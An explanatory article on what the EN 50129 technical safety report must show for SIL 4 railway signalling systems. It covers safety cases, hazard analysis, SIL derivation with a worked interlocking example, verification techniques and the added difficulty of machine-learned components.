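# The EN 50129 technical safety report at SIL 4: what it must show for a new railway control system, and for one with machine-learned parts

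## Railway signalling, its safety standards and the safety case

EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronic systems in railway signalling. For a railway to accept such a system, the supplier must write a safety case, the documented demonstration that the product meets its specified safety requirements. The engineering evidence goes into one part of the safety case, the technical safety report. How much the report must show depends on the safety integrity level (SIL) of the system's functions. At SIL 4, the highest of four levels, a function must fail dangerously less than once in a hundred million hours. Suppliers have met that requirement for decades with computers that follow rules written by engineers, but they have much less precedent to rely on when a component learns its behaviour from data.

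### What signalling does, and how it goes wrong

Railways use signalling because a train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, and it cannot steer around an obstacle.

An interlocking controls the signals and points (the movable rails where tracks divide) in an area. It blocks any combination of signals and point positions that could let trains collide or derail. Before a signal clears, the interlocking checks that the points along the route are correctly set and locked, that the track ahead is free and that no conflicting route is open. It then holds the route until the train has passed. The first interlockings used levers and sliding bars, and later ones used relays. Modern ones use computers, which usually combine a general program with data about the local track layout.

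An interlocking can show a driver a red signal but cannot make the driver stop, so train protection equipment on board compares the train's speed and position with its permission to move, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In the European Train Control System, the on-board computer keeps recalculating the speed from which the train could still stop in time.

Both kinds of system rely on having a safe state. The November 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) defines this as a "condition which continues to preserve safety", and calls a system fail-safe if it can enter or remain in such a state when something fails. On a railway the safe state is nearly always standstill, with signals at red and trains braked. In older equipment, a broken wire cuts the current to a relay, the relay drops under its own weight and the signal goes to red. An aircraft in flight has no comparable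 safe state. Even on a railway, standstill isn't safe everywhere (a burning train should not stop in a tunnel), and a system that stops trains too readily forces staff to use manual procedures, where people make mistakes.

In the same draft, CENELEC distinguishes a failure, which is an event, from a fault, which is an abnormal condition that could lead to an error. Faults are either random or systematic, and much of what a safety case contains depends on which kind it addresses.

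Random faults, such as a capacitor breaking down or a memory cell flipping, occur unpredictably. Engineers can estimate how often each type of part develops such a fault and combine the estimates into a rate for the whole system. They can also run two computers side by side, compare their results and stop the trains if the results differ.

A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or use, and it appears every time the conditions that trigger it recur. The 2015 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50126-1* (2018) notes that a fault, such as a design fault, may exist without any prior failure. Duplication does little to reveal systematic faults, because two computers running the same wrong program produce the same wrong output. There are also no catalogued failure rates for misunderstood requirements, as there are for hardware parts. The standards therefore address systematic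 faults mainly through the way people work, with techniques that become stricter as the SIL rises and checks by people independent of the designers.

### The family of standards

CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, publishes EN 50129 as part of a family of standards, and a signalling project normally has to deal with all of them.

EN 50126 is the general standard, covering rolling stock and power supply as well as signalling. Part 1 defines a life cycle from the first concept through design, validation and acceptance to decommissioning, with tasks in each phase for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety (RAMS). Part 2 deals only with safety and explains how to assess risk, turn it into requirements and derive SILs. CENELEC's *EN 50126-2* (2018) permits SILs only for electronic functions, so a mechanical lock never has one. Both parts date from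 2017, although some national editions are dated 2018.

EN 50716 of 2023, which replaced EN 50128, covers software. EN 50159 of 2010 covers safety-related communication, where a message may arrive late, damaged or from the wrong sender. EN 50129 covers the hardware, the electronic system as a whole, and the evidence needed to accept it. The introduction to the current edition, CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), describes EN 50126, EN 50716 and EN 50129 as the railway equivalent of EN 61508, the general standard series for the functional safety of electronic systems. A supplier who has shown compliance with the railway standards does not also have to show compliance with EN 61508.

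EN 50129 covers only functional safety, meaning the safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Hazards such as sharp edges and electric shock are outside its scope. CENELEC accepts that a cyberattack can make a system unsafe but leaves the security requirements to other standards. EN 50129 specifies what evidence a supplier must present but mostly leaves open who does the work, provided that the roles remain independent. It contains no approval procedure for safety authorities.

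The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes international counterparts to EN 50129 and EN 50126. In 2025 it issued a second edition of IEC 62425, which has the same title as EN 50129 and first appeared in 2007 (IEC, 2025). That year it also replaced IEC 62278, published in 2002, with a two-part version derived from EN 50126.

### Three editions of EN 50129

CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2003) was the first full European standard on accepting safety-related electronic signalling systems. Earlier guidance consisted of the 1998 forerunner ENV 50129, some differing national recommendations and general advice from the International Union of Railways.

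The second edition followed in November 2018. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2018) gave the safety case its own clause and added material on reused systems, development tools and security threats. For a SIL 4 supplier, the most noticeable change would have been that two sets of advice became requirements: the tables of techniques against faults, and the supplementary technical information on independence and fault analysis, which the committee merged into the annex on managing faults.

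CENELEC approved the third edition on 20 April 2026 and published it in May. Its member countries have until 31 May 2027 to adopt it and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards, the 2018 edition among them. The foreword by CENELEC lists these significant technical changes:

- updated requirements and guidance on safety qualification tests (Clause 5);
- updates on safety-related tools and on cybersecurity (Clause 6);
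- a further update on cybersecurity in the clause on the safety case (Clause 7), where a large part of the text on the technical safety report has moved into a table;
- a more readable version of the insulation requirements (Annex C);
- a new column for Basic Integrity, the category below SIL 1, in the tables of techniques (Annex E).

The revision is modest. The eight clauses and annexes A to G keep their places and subjects, so an account of the technical safety report written for the 2018 edition is still a fair guide to the new one, though not to its exact wording. That list omits a change in scope. The 2018 edition concentrated on the life cycle from phase 5, when designers divide the requirements among the parts of a system, whereas the 2026 edition starts from phase 4, when the requirements are specified.

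The two editions overlap for three years. The new edition does not necessarily apply to systems that a railway accepts before the 2029 date, but it does apply, so far as reasonably practicable, to later modifications of them. A modified system may therefore have new parts that comply with the new edition alongside old parts that comply with the previous one.

### What a safety case contains

Müller, Drewes and colleagues (2017), in *The Formal Representation of the Safety Case Processes*, turned the railway standards into flow diagrams so that engineers could see what had to happen in what order. EN 50129 resisted this somewhat. It describes the structure of a document more than a process, and it leans heavily on documents that a project produces under the other standards. Müller and colleagues worked from the older editions and list six parts:

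1. Definition of system: what exactly the case is about, and where its boundary runs.
2. Quality management report: evidence that the organisation kept its work under control, so that the product tested is the product designed and delivered.
3. Safety management report: evidence that people looked for hazards, recorded them and followed them up. The safety plan and the hazard log belong to this work, as do verification, validation and the rules on who must be independent of whom.
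4. Technical safety report: evidence that the design itself is safe, when everything works and when something fails.
5. Related safety cases: the other cases on which this one depends.
6. Conclusion.

Before a system can be accepted, there must be evidence of quality management, of safety management, and of functional and technical safety. Parts 2, 3 and 4 of the safety case provide this evidence, in that order. Good management makes mistakes less likely, but it cannot show that a particular circuit or program is safe. Part 4 must show that, and in the 2026 edition of the standard it takes up about eight of the twelve pages on the safety case.

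The first part of a safety case defines the system. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) describes a safety case for SafeCap, a software tool meant to replace some of the manual checking and testing of interlocking programs. The system definition has to cover the tool's objectives, functions, elements and boundary, its physical and functional interfaces, its environment, and the safety measures and assumptions already in place. The developers then look for hazards at that boundary, so they will miss some if they draw it in the wrong place.

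An independent safety assessor usually examines the finished case and judges, in a separate report, whether the system meets its safety requirements and is fit for its purpose.

### Generic product, generic application, specific application

In the 2015 draft of EN 50126-2, CENELEC distinguishes three types of safety case to avoid proving the same computer safe again for every station.

A case for a generic product covers something usable in different classes of application, such as a computer platform that could run an interlocking or a level crossing. The analysis assumes no particular use. A case for a generic application covers one class of use, such as that platform programmed as an interlocking under one country's signalling rules, and defines the process engineers will use to adapt the system to each site. A case for a specific application covers one installation, such as the interlocking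 for a particular station's track layout, and includes its physical implementation.

Each type of safety case builds on the one before, and the fifth part of the document refers to those earlier cases. The case for the station refers to the case for the national interlocking, which refers to the case for the platform. Conditions carry over from each case to the next. If the makers of the platform assumed a maximum temperature or a yearly test, every later user has to meet that condition or show why it doesn't matter.

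One country's authority can rely on another's assessment, a practice called cross-acceptance, for the two generic types of safety case but not for the specific type, since no two stations are alike. However, only a safety case of the specific type is enough for trains to run. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, states in its checklist for project safety cases that only the application-specific level can support acceptance.

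According to Weits and Stanghellini (2019), who draw on experience at the engineering firm Movares and the supplier Alstom in *Misuse of safety cases*, any change after assessment invalidates the safety case unless someone repeats the assessment or shows the change to be insignificant. Projects therefore avoid changes, including improvements. In one example, there was a small error in the calculation of approach distances, which an interlocking uses to decide whether a signaller can safely cancel a route in front of a train. Instead of correcting the generic application, the project told signallers to release a route by hand only if they knew that no train was approaching, or that any approaching train had stopped. This rule stayed in force for a long time.

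Weits and Stanghellini say they simplified their examples and call their paper "to some extent" a work of fiction, so it cannot be used to judge how common the problem is. They propose treating the safety case as a snapshot of continuous safety work. They quote Wim Coenraad, who argued in 2009 that a supplier with sound, well-documented processes should need no more than ten pages and two weeks to write a safety case. His estimate may be about right for a familiar type of system, but it is hard to believe for one unlike anything its assessor has seen.

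### Novel systems and machine-learned components

Most new signalling products are similar to existing ones. A supplier's next interlocking has a predecessor with years in service, railways have accepted several similar rival products, and assessors know what a good safety argument for it looks like. For a safety case, a control system is novel if it has no service history and no railway has accepted a closely comparable system. There may also be no agreed method for showing that its kind of technology is safe.

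The lack of an agreed method is the most serious of these gaps, because without one neither the supplier nor the assessor knows what evidence would be enough. Service history, by contrast, accumulates with time, and a first acceptance makes a second one easier.

In CENELEC's 2015 draft of EN 50126-2, safety requirements can come from established codes of practice, a similar system, or an explicit estimate of the risk. The first two are of little use for a novel system, so its supplier and the railway must estimate the risk from the beginning and defend the estimate. A novel system also cannot claim what Weits and Stanghellini call grandfather rights, under which projects sometimes keep using data preparation tools that predate the 2011 software standard without validating them against it.

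The novel systems of most interest at present contain machine-learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data rather than from written rules. The usual example is a neural network that finds people and vehicles in camera images. Its developers supply many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Engineers do not write a rule for what a person on the track looks like, so a reviewer has no such rule to check.

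The performance of a component of this kind depends heavily on the conditions it works in. Engineers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. The term comes from self-driving cars. For a train, the ODD might specify the lines, the range of speeds, the weather and the light. Evidence gathered on clear days does little to show how the system will perform in fog. If the ODD excludes fog, there must be a way to detect it and respond.

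The grade of automation (GoA), a scale that began with metros, determines how much depends on the automation. At GoA 1 a driver drives the train, supervised by train protection. At GoA 2 the system starts and stops the train, but a driver in the cab still watches the track and can intervene. GoA 3 has an attendant on board but no driver, and GoA 4 needs no staff on the train. Metros have run at GoA 4 since the 1980s. They mostly run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, often with doors along the platform edge, so the control system seldom has to recognise anything on the track. An open main line has level crossings, fallen trees and people taking short cuts across the track. If nobody is in the cab, equipment must watch the track instead, which is the task for which developers most often turn to machine learning.

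## From a hazard to a SIL 4 requirement

Engineers derive a function's SIL in steps, starting with the railway as a whole. They define the system, look for hazards at its boundary and estimate the risk from each hazard. From the risk they set a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest rate per hour at which the hazard may occur. They then divide the THR among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard. Each function's share is its tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), which determines its SIL.

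If the team overlooks a hazard, no function will be required to prevent it. The technical safety report can then be correct on every point while the hazard remains uncontrolled.

### The hourglass

CENELEC's *EN 50126-2* (2018) arranges the derivation as an hourglass. In the upper half, the railway duty holder, the body accountable for operating the railway, defines the system, identifies the hazards, works out what accidents could follow and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The supplier is responsible for the lower half. It looks for causes of each hazard inside the product, designs measures against them and demonstrates that the measures work. The specification of system requirements forms the neck and lists the hazards and their associated safety requirements.

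The railway knows how many trains pass a junction, how fast they run and what its staff do when equipment fails, while the supplier knows the circuits and the code. To design an interlocking, the supplier needs to know how often it is allowed to make a collision possible, but not how many passengers a collision at that junction might kill. Dividing the work this way also makes it easier to sell one product to several railways.

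This division works less well for a novel system. A railway can list the hazards of a familiar interlocking mostly from experience, but with new technology the supplier may be the first to find out how it can go wrong. Hazards found during design therefore go back up the hourglass to the risk assessment, along with conditions on how the railway may use the product. CENELEC also wants each project to settle who is responsible for what, so that no task is missed between the two halves.

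The safety requirements are likely to have a gap where people are involved, because CENELEC's definition of a technical system includes the design of its interfaces with human operators but excludes the operators and their actions. A signaller's mistake is therefore not a failure of the interlocking, though a confusing display that leads to the mistake may well be.

### Finding the hazards

In the European Union, the risk assessment also has a legal basis in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). The regulation applies to anyone who makes a significant change to the railway (the "proposer"). To decide whether a change is significant, the proposer considers the worst credible result of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, whether it could be monitored or reversed afterwards, and any earlier small changes to the same system. A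 control system with no service history will almost always count as a significant change.

The proposer's definition of the system must include the assumptions that set the limits of the risk assessment, such as a maximum train speed. A team with wide-ranging expertise must then identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards of the whole system, its functions where appropriate, and its interfaces.

Whether an event is a hazard or a cause of one depends on where the system boundary is drawn. For the supplier of a train detector, the hazard is that the detector reports an occupied section of track as clear. For the supplier of the interlocking that uses the detector, this false report is one of several possible causes of a larger hazard: the interlocking authorises a train to enter an occupied section. The interlocking's supplier must also find the other causes.

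The team can set aside a hazard whose risk is so small that no further safety measure would be reasonable. It must still record the hazard and justify the decision, and the risks it sets aside must not add up to more than a defined proportion of the total risk. Without that limit, a team could split one serious hazard into many small ones and set them all aside.

### Three ways to accept a risk

Under the regulation, a proposer can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways.

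The easiest option is to follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard if applied correctly. The code must be relevant to the hazard. It must also be widely recognised in the railway sector, or the proposer must justify it to the independent assessment body. The proposer then need not analyse the risk further, and following the code becomes the safety requirement. A supplier might use EN 50159 in this way for hazards from late or corrupted messages.

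Another way is to compare the system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. It must also still qualify for approval today in the country concerned, which excludes old installations that remain in service but would no longer be approved. Where the new system deviates from the reference, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe.

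The remaining principle is explicit risk estimation. The proposer estimates how often the hazard will occur and how bad the consequences will be, then compares the result with a criterion based on European law or notified national rules. This is compulsory for any hazard that the other two principles do not cover. The European Commission notes in its recitals that explicit estimation is "frequently used for complex or innovative changes". A widely recognised code takes years of shared experience to write, and a novel system has no similar system in service to be compared with.

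Even a novel system seldom needs explicit risk estimation for every hazard, because the proposer chooses a risk acceptance principle for each one. A supplier can rely on established codes for the power supply and the communication links, and use explicit estimation only for the new parts. The assessment body must not impose a principle, but it checks that the proposer has applied the chosen one properly.

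Numbers for the estimate are hard to find for a new system because it has no accident records. Much therefore depends on expert judgement and on data from equipment that is only partly similar. The regulation requires that minor changes in the assumptions do not lead to significantly different requirements. If a slightly more pessimistic assumption about drivers' reactions would change the design, the estimate is too sensitive to its assumptions to be used.

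### The design targets in European law

The regulation has included two numerical targets for failures of electrical, electronic and programmable systems since it was amended in 2015. Proposers may use these targets when they choose explicit risk estimation (European Commission, 2015).

- If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, one that typically affects many people and kills several, the target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour.
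- If it could lead directly to a critical accident, one that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is at most 10⁻⁷ per operating hour.

"Directly" means that no other failure has to happen first. The risk needs no further reduction if the proposer demonstrates the relevant rate, controls systematic faults through suitable safety and quality processes, and records the conditions under which the system can safely become part of the railway.

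The targets exist mainly so that one country will recognise another's assessment. They are the strictest that anyone may demand for that purpose, although a country can set stricter ones through a notified national rule if it needs to maintain its existing level of safety. A proposer can also use a less demanding target where a barrier outside the system, such as an operating rule, makes up the difference. Applying the targets is more complicated than the numbers suggest, and the *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets* (2017) from the European Union Agency for Railways runs to 139 pages.

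On 24 June 2026 the committee of member states gave a positive opinion on a mandate for the railway agency to revise the EU's common safety methods, including this regulation. The aims include a clearer distinction between significant and insignificant changes and clearer rules for companies that share or transfer risks, according to the Swedish infrastructure ministry's report of the meeting, *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (Landsbygds- och infrastrukturdepartementet, 2026). The report mentions no plan to change the two design targets.

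### From a hazard rate to a SIL

In the simplest case, the THR follows from a division. If the railway can accept accidents of a certain kind at a rate A per hour, and a fraction p of the occurrences of a hazard lead to such an accident, then

THR = A / p.

Choosing A is partly a policy decision. An annex to CENELEC's EN 50126-2 describes three criteria that different countries have used. One requires risk to be reduced to a level as low as reasonably practicable. Another, French in origin, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The third compares the added risk with the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

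The supplier next works out which functions can cause the hazard and gives each one a TFFR. A table then gives the SIL for each TFFR. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Alstom, gives the bands for the four levels, and the 2024 CENELEC draft of EN 50129 gives the limit for basic integrity. The last column converts each rate into the average time between dangerous failures of one function in continuous use.

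| Level | TFFR per hour and function | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| Basic integrity | 10⁻⁵ or higher | about 11 years or less |

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues equate SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which is about right for the strictest end of the band. At the other end, the figure is nearer 11,000 years. A country may have many SIL 4 functions. With a thousand in continuous use, each failing at a rate just under 10⁻⁸ per hour, it should expect a dangerous failure about every eleven years.

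The Alstom engineers cite the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking and the control of the speed profile are at SIL 4 and the management of the train doors is at SIL 3. All of these are functions. When people speak of a "SIL 4 computer", they mean one that is fit to carry out SIL 4 functions if its users keep to the conditions in its safety case.

The Alstom table uses the THR as its heading, although a SIL is assigned to a function according to its TFFR. Using the THR instead can change the resulting SIL, as the following example shows.

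### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and much simpler than the real figures for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which are in *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023) by UNISIG, a consortium of signalling suppliers. That document divides up the target for the core hazard, which the EEIG ERTMS Users Group (2022), representing railways, describes as a train exceeding the safe speed or distance as advised to the equipment. The Users Group adds that EN 50129 calls for further analysis of causes, based on the design of the particular system.

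Suppose a railway wants a new interlocking for a junction, and one hazard at the interlocking's boundary is "train authorised into an occupied section". A collision there could kill many people, so the railway decides to accept no more than 10⁻⁹ such collisions per hour. Under the operating rules, trains approach the junction slowly enough that a driver should be able to stop short of any train in view. The analysts have evidence that drivers fail to do so in one case out of ten. The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is therefore 10⁻⁹ / 0.1, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.

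The supplier finds three functions, any one of which could cause the hazard by failing. Their failure rates therefore add up, and the total must not exceed the THR.

| Function | Dangerous failure | TFFR per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train detection | Reports an occupied section as clear | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| Route logic | Clears the signal although detection reports a train | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| Signal output | Shows a proceed signal when the logic has commanded stop | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
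| Total | | 10⁻⁸ | |

The THR of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to SIL 3 in the SIL table, but each of the three functions may use only part of that rate, so all three are at SIL 4.

The supplier chose the 4:4:2 split and could have chosen another, for instance to give a larger share of the THR to a detector that is hard to improve. The result is fairly stable. If drivers fail to stop in 15% of cases instead of 10%, the THR falls to about 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, and with the same split all three functions stay within the SIL 4 band.

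If the railway removes the driver and nothing replaces the driver's lookout, every occurrence of the hazard may end in a collision. The THR then drops to 10⁻⁹, so the interlocking must meet a requirement ten times stricter even though it has not changed. Three equal shares would be about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, which is below the lowest rate in the table. The supplier would have to change the design, perhaps so that two independent functions must both fail before the hazard occurs, or the railway would have to find another barrier.

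The arithmetic changes when two functions must both fail. Another annex to EN 50126-2 lists mixing failure rates with probabilities as a common mistake. The one in ten in the example is a probability, whereas 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is a rate. Multiplying two rates gives a number "per hour squared", which is meaningless unless the calculation also includes how long the first fault can stay hidden. The calculation is also wrong if one cause, such as a shared power supply, can disable both functions at once.

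### Rates for hardware, methods for software

The supplier next has to show that each function keeps within its TFFR. For random hardware faults, the supplier calculates this from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose that a transistor in the signal output can fail by short circuit, which would light the proceed signal, at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate alone is ten times the function's TFFR. The supplier therefore needs a circuit that detects the short and turns the signal to red, and can calculate how much this reduces the rate of dangerous failures.

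The route logic has a TFFR too, but much of it is software, and no comparable calculation exists for a programming mistake. How often a mistake causes a failure depends on the station. A fault in handling two simultaneous route requests might cause a failure every week at a busy junction and never on a branch line. Engineers will correct the faults they know about, and they can't count the rest. Testing can't show that the software meets its TFFR either, because a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in about 28,500 years.

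For systematic faults, therefore, the SIL determines which methods EN 50129 prescribes. The European Commission's regulation likewise requires a proposer to control systematic faults with processes "commensurate with the harmonised design target" and defined in recognised standards, so no one has to calculate a failure rate for the software.

One objection is that the link between the rate and the methods is only a convention. The SIL 4 band is ten times stricter than the SIL 3 band, but no measurement behind the table shows that SIL 4 methods leave a tenth as many dangerous mistakes in a program. The boundaries are also arbitrary. Moving a TFFR from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ hardly changes the risk, but it changes the level and therefore the methods. The legal target of 10⁻⁷ lies exactly on the line between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Worse, because the rate and the methods share a label, people are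 more likely to claim that SIL 4 software fails less than once in a hundred million hours, which nobody has shown.

The usual reply is that the table is meant to allocate effort, not predict failures. A function that could kill hundreds of people needs more checking than one that could delay a train. Projects need a rule for how much more, and a rough shared rule is better than arguing the question again on every contract. Requiring a failure rate for software would not help, because suppliers would have to invent the number.

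The reply convincingly justifies using the risk to decide how strictly people must work, but it does not justify quoting 10⁻⁹ for a program as if it were a property of the code. It also depends on the assumption that the prescribed methods are good at keeping dangerous mistakes out. The evidence for that assumption is experience with programs that engineers wrote as rules, and it does not apply to a machine-learned component merely because the component has the same TFFR.

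## What the technical safety report contains and how it shows correct operation

In the technical safety report, the supplier gives calculated rates for random hardware faults and a record of methods, checks and results for systematic faults. EN 50129 arranges this evidence in six sections. *Safety Assessment Report DK-STM Cubicle* (Nordland, 2015) lists the sections from the 2003 edition. Nordland, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, was assessing a cabinet for an on-board module that lets trains with European equipment run on Danish lines that have an older protection system.

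| Section of the report | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | What is the design, which safety principles does it rely on, and how safe does the supplier claim it is? |
| 2. Assurance of correct functional operation | Does the system do what its requirements demand when nothing is broken? |
| 3. Effects of faults | Does it stay safe when something breaks? |
| 4. Operation with external influences | Does it still work safely in heat, vibration and electrical interference? |
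| 5. Safety-related application conditions | What must users do, or avoid doing, for the safety case to hold? |
| 6. Safety qualification tests | Does the system prove itself under real operating conditions before full acceptance? |

The 2026 edition very probably keeps these six sections, though much of their text has moved into a table. CENELEC mentions no change to the sections themselves, and the new edition still has separate headings for effects of faults, application conditions and qualification tests.

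In CENELEC's *SIST EN 50129* (2003), the Slovenian publication of the first edition, one annex gives the detailed requirements for sections 2 to 6 of the report. As of 2026, that annex deals only with faults, and the rules on application conditions and qualification tests are in the clause on development. A supplier updating an old report can probably keep its headings but will have to look for the requirements in new places.

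Real reports don't always follow the list. The report for the Danish cabinet had no overview of the design, although the first chapter of the safety case had one. It also left out three findings by the validator, but the supplier dealt with these elsewhere in the safety case, and Nordland accepted how they had been closed.

Most of the evidence is in other documents. *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, which O'Sullivan wrote for the Irish regulator, allows a project to refer to detailed evidence instead of reproducing it, if the references are precise. Where a project refers to its safety plan, the reference must describe what the project has achieved, not what it intends to do. This helps an assessor, because a planned test can look much like a test result in a long list of references.

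### Correct operation when nothing is broken

The second section of the technical safety report concerns a system with fault-free hardware in normal surroundings. CENELEC's 2024 draft of EN 50129 defines a function as an action with "a defined output in response to a defined input". Someone can therefore work out in advance what the system should do in a given situation, and then check whether it does.

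This section of the technical safety report is mostly about finding design mistakes, because the next section deals with random faults. It covers the architecture, interfaces, system requirements, safety requirements, hardware and software.

An assessor expects a description of the architecture, with diagrams, that shows which unit carries out which function and what separates the safety-related parts from the rest. In the worked example, the invented junction interlocking has three SIL 4 functions, which are train detection, route logic and signal output. The supplier might add an ordinary computer so that maintenance staff can read fault messages. This computer may need little further attention if it can only read from the route logic, but if it can also write to the route logic's memory, a mistake in ordinary office software could clear a signal, and the description has to show what prevents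 this.

The interface specification covers what passes between units and across the system boundary. O'Sullivan asks for internal and external interfaces, both physical and functional, and for the interface with the safety management of the railway that will use the system. For each signal, the specification should give the permitted values, the timing and what the receiver does if nothing arrives. At the junction, train detection might report every half second whether a section is clear. If two seconds pass without a report, the route logic must treat the section as occupied. Two teams can each build a correct unit and still produce a dangerous system if one assumes that a missing report means "no change". The assessor therefore also expects results from tests of the units connected together.

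The supplier then has to show that the system meets both the system requirements specification, which covers everything the railway wants, and the safety requirements specification, which covers the safety functions and the integrity each one needs. The main evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification checks the output of each development phase against the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation checks the finished system against the original safety requirements. An assessor expects a report that gives a result for every requirement and links each requirement to its evidence.

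This evidence must be updated when the product changes. In SINTEF's *Safety Assessment Report for the STM DK Generic Application* (2017), which covers the Danish module itself, the demonstration of compliance with the safety requirements consists of one system validation report and four "delta" reports on later changes. Delta reports save the supplier from repeating every test, but they give the assessor the harder task of judging whether the older results still apply to unchanged parts that now work alongside changed ones.

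For the hardware, the usual evidence is drawings, parts lists, calculations and test reports. The designers of the signal output might calculate whether the lamp receives enough current at the lowest supply voltage and through the longest permitted cable, then check the result on a test bench. Factory inspection records should show that the units delivered match the unit tested.

Correct operation is harder to show for programmable chips. Engineers describe the chip's logic in a language much like a programming language, and software tools turn the description into a circuit. A mistake in the description is a hardware design fault that behaves like a programming fault. An annex of EN 50129 covers these chips and sets out a life cycle of requirements, design, coding, verification and validation, similar to the one for software. The annex is guidance and is not mandatory. Its recommended measures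 are simpler for simple chips than for complex ones.

For the software, the assessor expects the documents that EN 50716 calls for: requirements, architecture, design, source code, test reports, a validation report and a separate assessment of the software. The technical safety report usually refers to these and states which software version they cover. The version matters because even a thorough validation of version 3.1 is not evidence about version 3.2. The supplier should also list the known defects and explain why each one cannot lead to a hazard.

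### Techniques against systematic faults

EN 50129 and EN 50716 use tables to set out the methods that each SIL demands against systematic faults.

The nine tables in Annex E of the 2026 edition cover safety planning, requirements, organisation, architecture, design features, failure analysis, implementation, verification and validation, and operation and maintenance. EN 50716 has its own tables for software. Each row lists a technique, and the columns give its grade at each integrity level.

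The software tables use five grades. A supplier must use a mandatory technique. A highly recommended technique is the normal choice, and a supplier who omits it must explain why and say what replaces it. A recommended technique is useful but easier to omit. A dash means there is no recommendation for or against the technique. A supplier needs a good reason to use a technique graded "not recommended". Annex E grades its techniques on a similar scale.

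At SIL 4, EN 50128 of 2011, the predecessor of EN 50716, makes it mandatory to trace requirements to code and tests, and to do black-box testing, which checks the program against its requirements without looking at the code. Static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, and formal proof are highly recommended. Using artificial intelligence to correct faults is not recommended, nor is dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself during operation to work around a fault.

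A supplier does not have to use every highly recommended technique, because EN 50128 approves certain combinations. For verification and testing at SIL 3 and SIL 4, the approved combination combines the two mandatory techniques with tests that run the code, measurement of how much of the code the tests reach, and one of three further techniques, which are formal proof, static analysis and a study of how software errors would affect the system. A supplier who chooses static analysis can therefore comply at SIL 4 without formal proof. If a supplier uses an approved combination, the assessor accepts the choice and checks only that the project applied the techniques properly.

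Any other choice needs a written justification, preferably agreed with the assessor before the work starts. Suppose the supplier of the route logic wants to test every branch of the program but cannot reach some because they handle conditions that should never occur, such as a section that is both clear and occupied. A sound justification would list these branches, explain why no test can reach them and provide for two engineers to inspect each one by hand. It would identify the mistakes that the missing tests would have caught and show what else will catch them. Cost or habit is not a sufficient justification, although both are probably common reasons for wanting an exception.

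SINTEF's terms in the Danish case show how an assessor can deal with such departures. Nordland calls a claim acceptable if it substantially complies with the standards and can have its intended effect. A claim that does not comply is still tolerable if it harms neither safety nor suitability for use. Where evidence is missing, the assessor can enter a reservation on the assumption that the supplier will provide it later. If acceptable evidence never arrives, the assessor's conclusion is no longer valid.

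The 2011 software standard supports the objection that only convention links failure rates to methods. In its tables of methods, the columns for SIL 3 and SIL 4 are almost identical, so a programmer moving from one level to the other has little new to do. The larger step for software is from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

### Who may check whose work

Many of these techniques depend on a second person finding what the first one missed. In the 2024 draft, CENELEC defines independence of roles as "freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity".

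Intellectual independence matters because people tend to test their own understanding of a requirement. Suppose the requirement is that a section becomes clear "when the train has left", and the designer takes this to mean when the front of the train has passed the far end. If the same person writes the program and the tests, every test will pass, even though the program will treat the section as clear while the rear of a long train is still in it. A verifier who starts again from the requirement has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

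Shared management can put pressure on the validator, because a project manager with a delivery date has reasons to want a favourable validation report. Under the software standards, the designer, the verifier and the validator at SIL 3 and SIL 4 must be different people, and the validator must not report to the project manager. EN 50129 sets its own arrangement for each SIL, covering the work from architecture to acceptance. For the Danish cabinet, Nordland examined the document on organisation and staff competence and noted that the validator was independent of the project manager.

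The assessor is entirely outside the project. SINTEF worked for Banedanmark, the Danish railway infrastructure manager, and examined documents from the supplier, Siemens. If any needed updating or raised questions, SINTEF asked for more and repeated the process until it had enough information. The first issue of the cabinet assessment is dated June 2015 and the final one October 2015.

The definition of the assessor's task has become narrower. CENELEC's 2003 edition has the assessor determine whether the product meets "the specified requirements" and is fit for its purpose. The 2024 draft refers only to safety requirements and to fitness for purpose in relation to safety. An interlocking that keeps its signals at red for an hour every morning could fail the 2003 test, but an assessor applying the draft wording might have to pass it, unless the delays lead staff to use manual procedures that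 create new risks.

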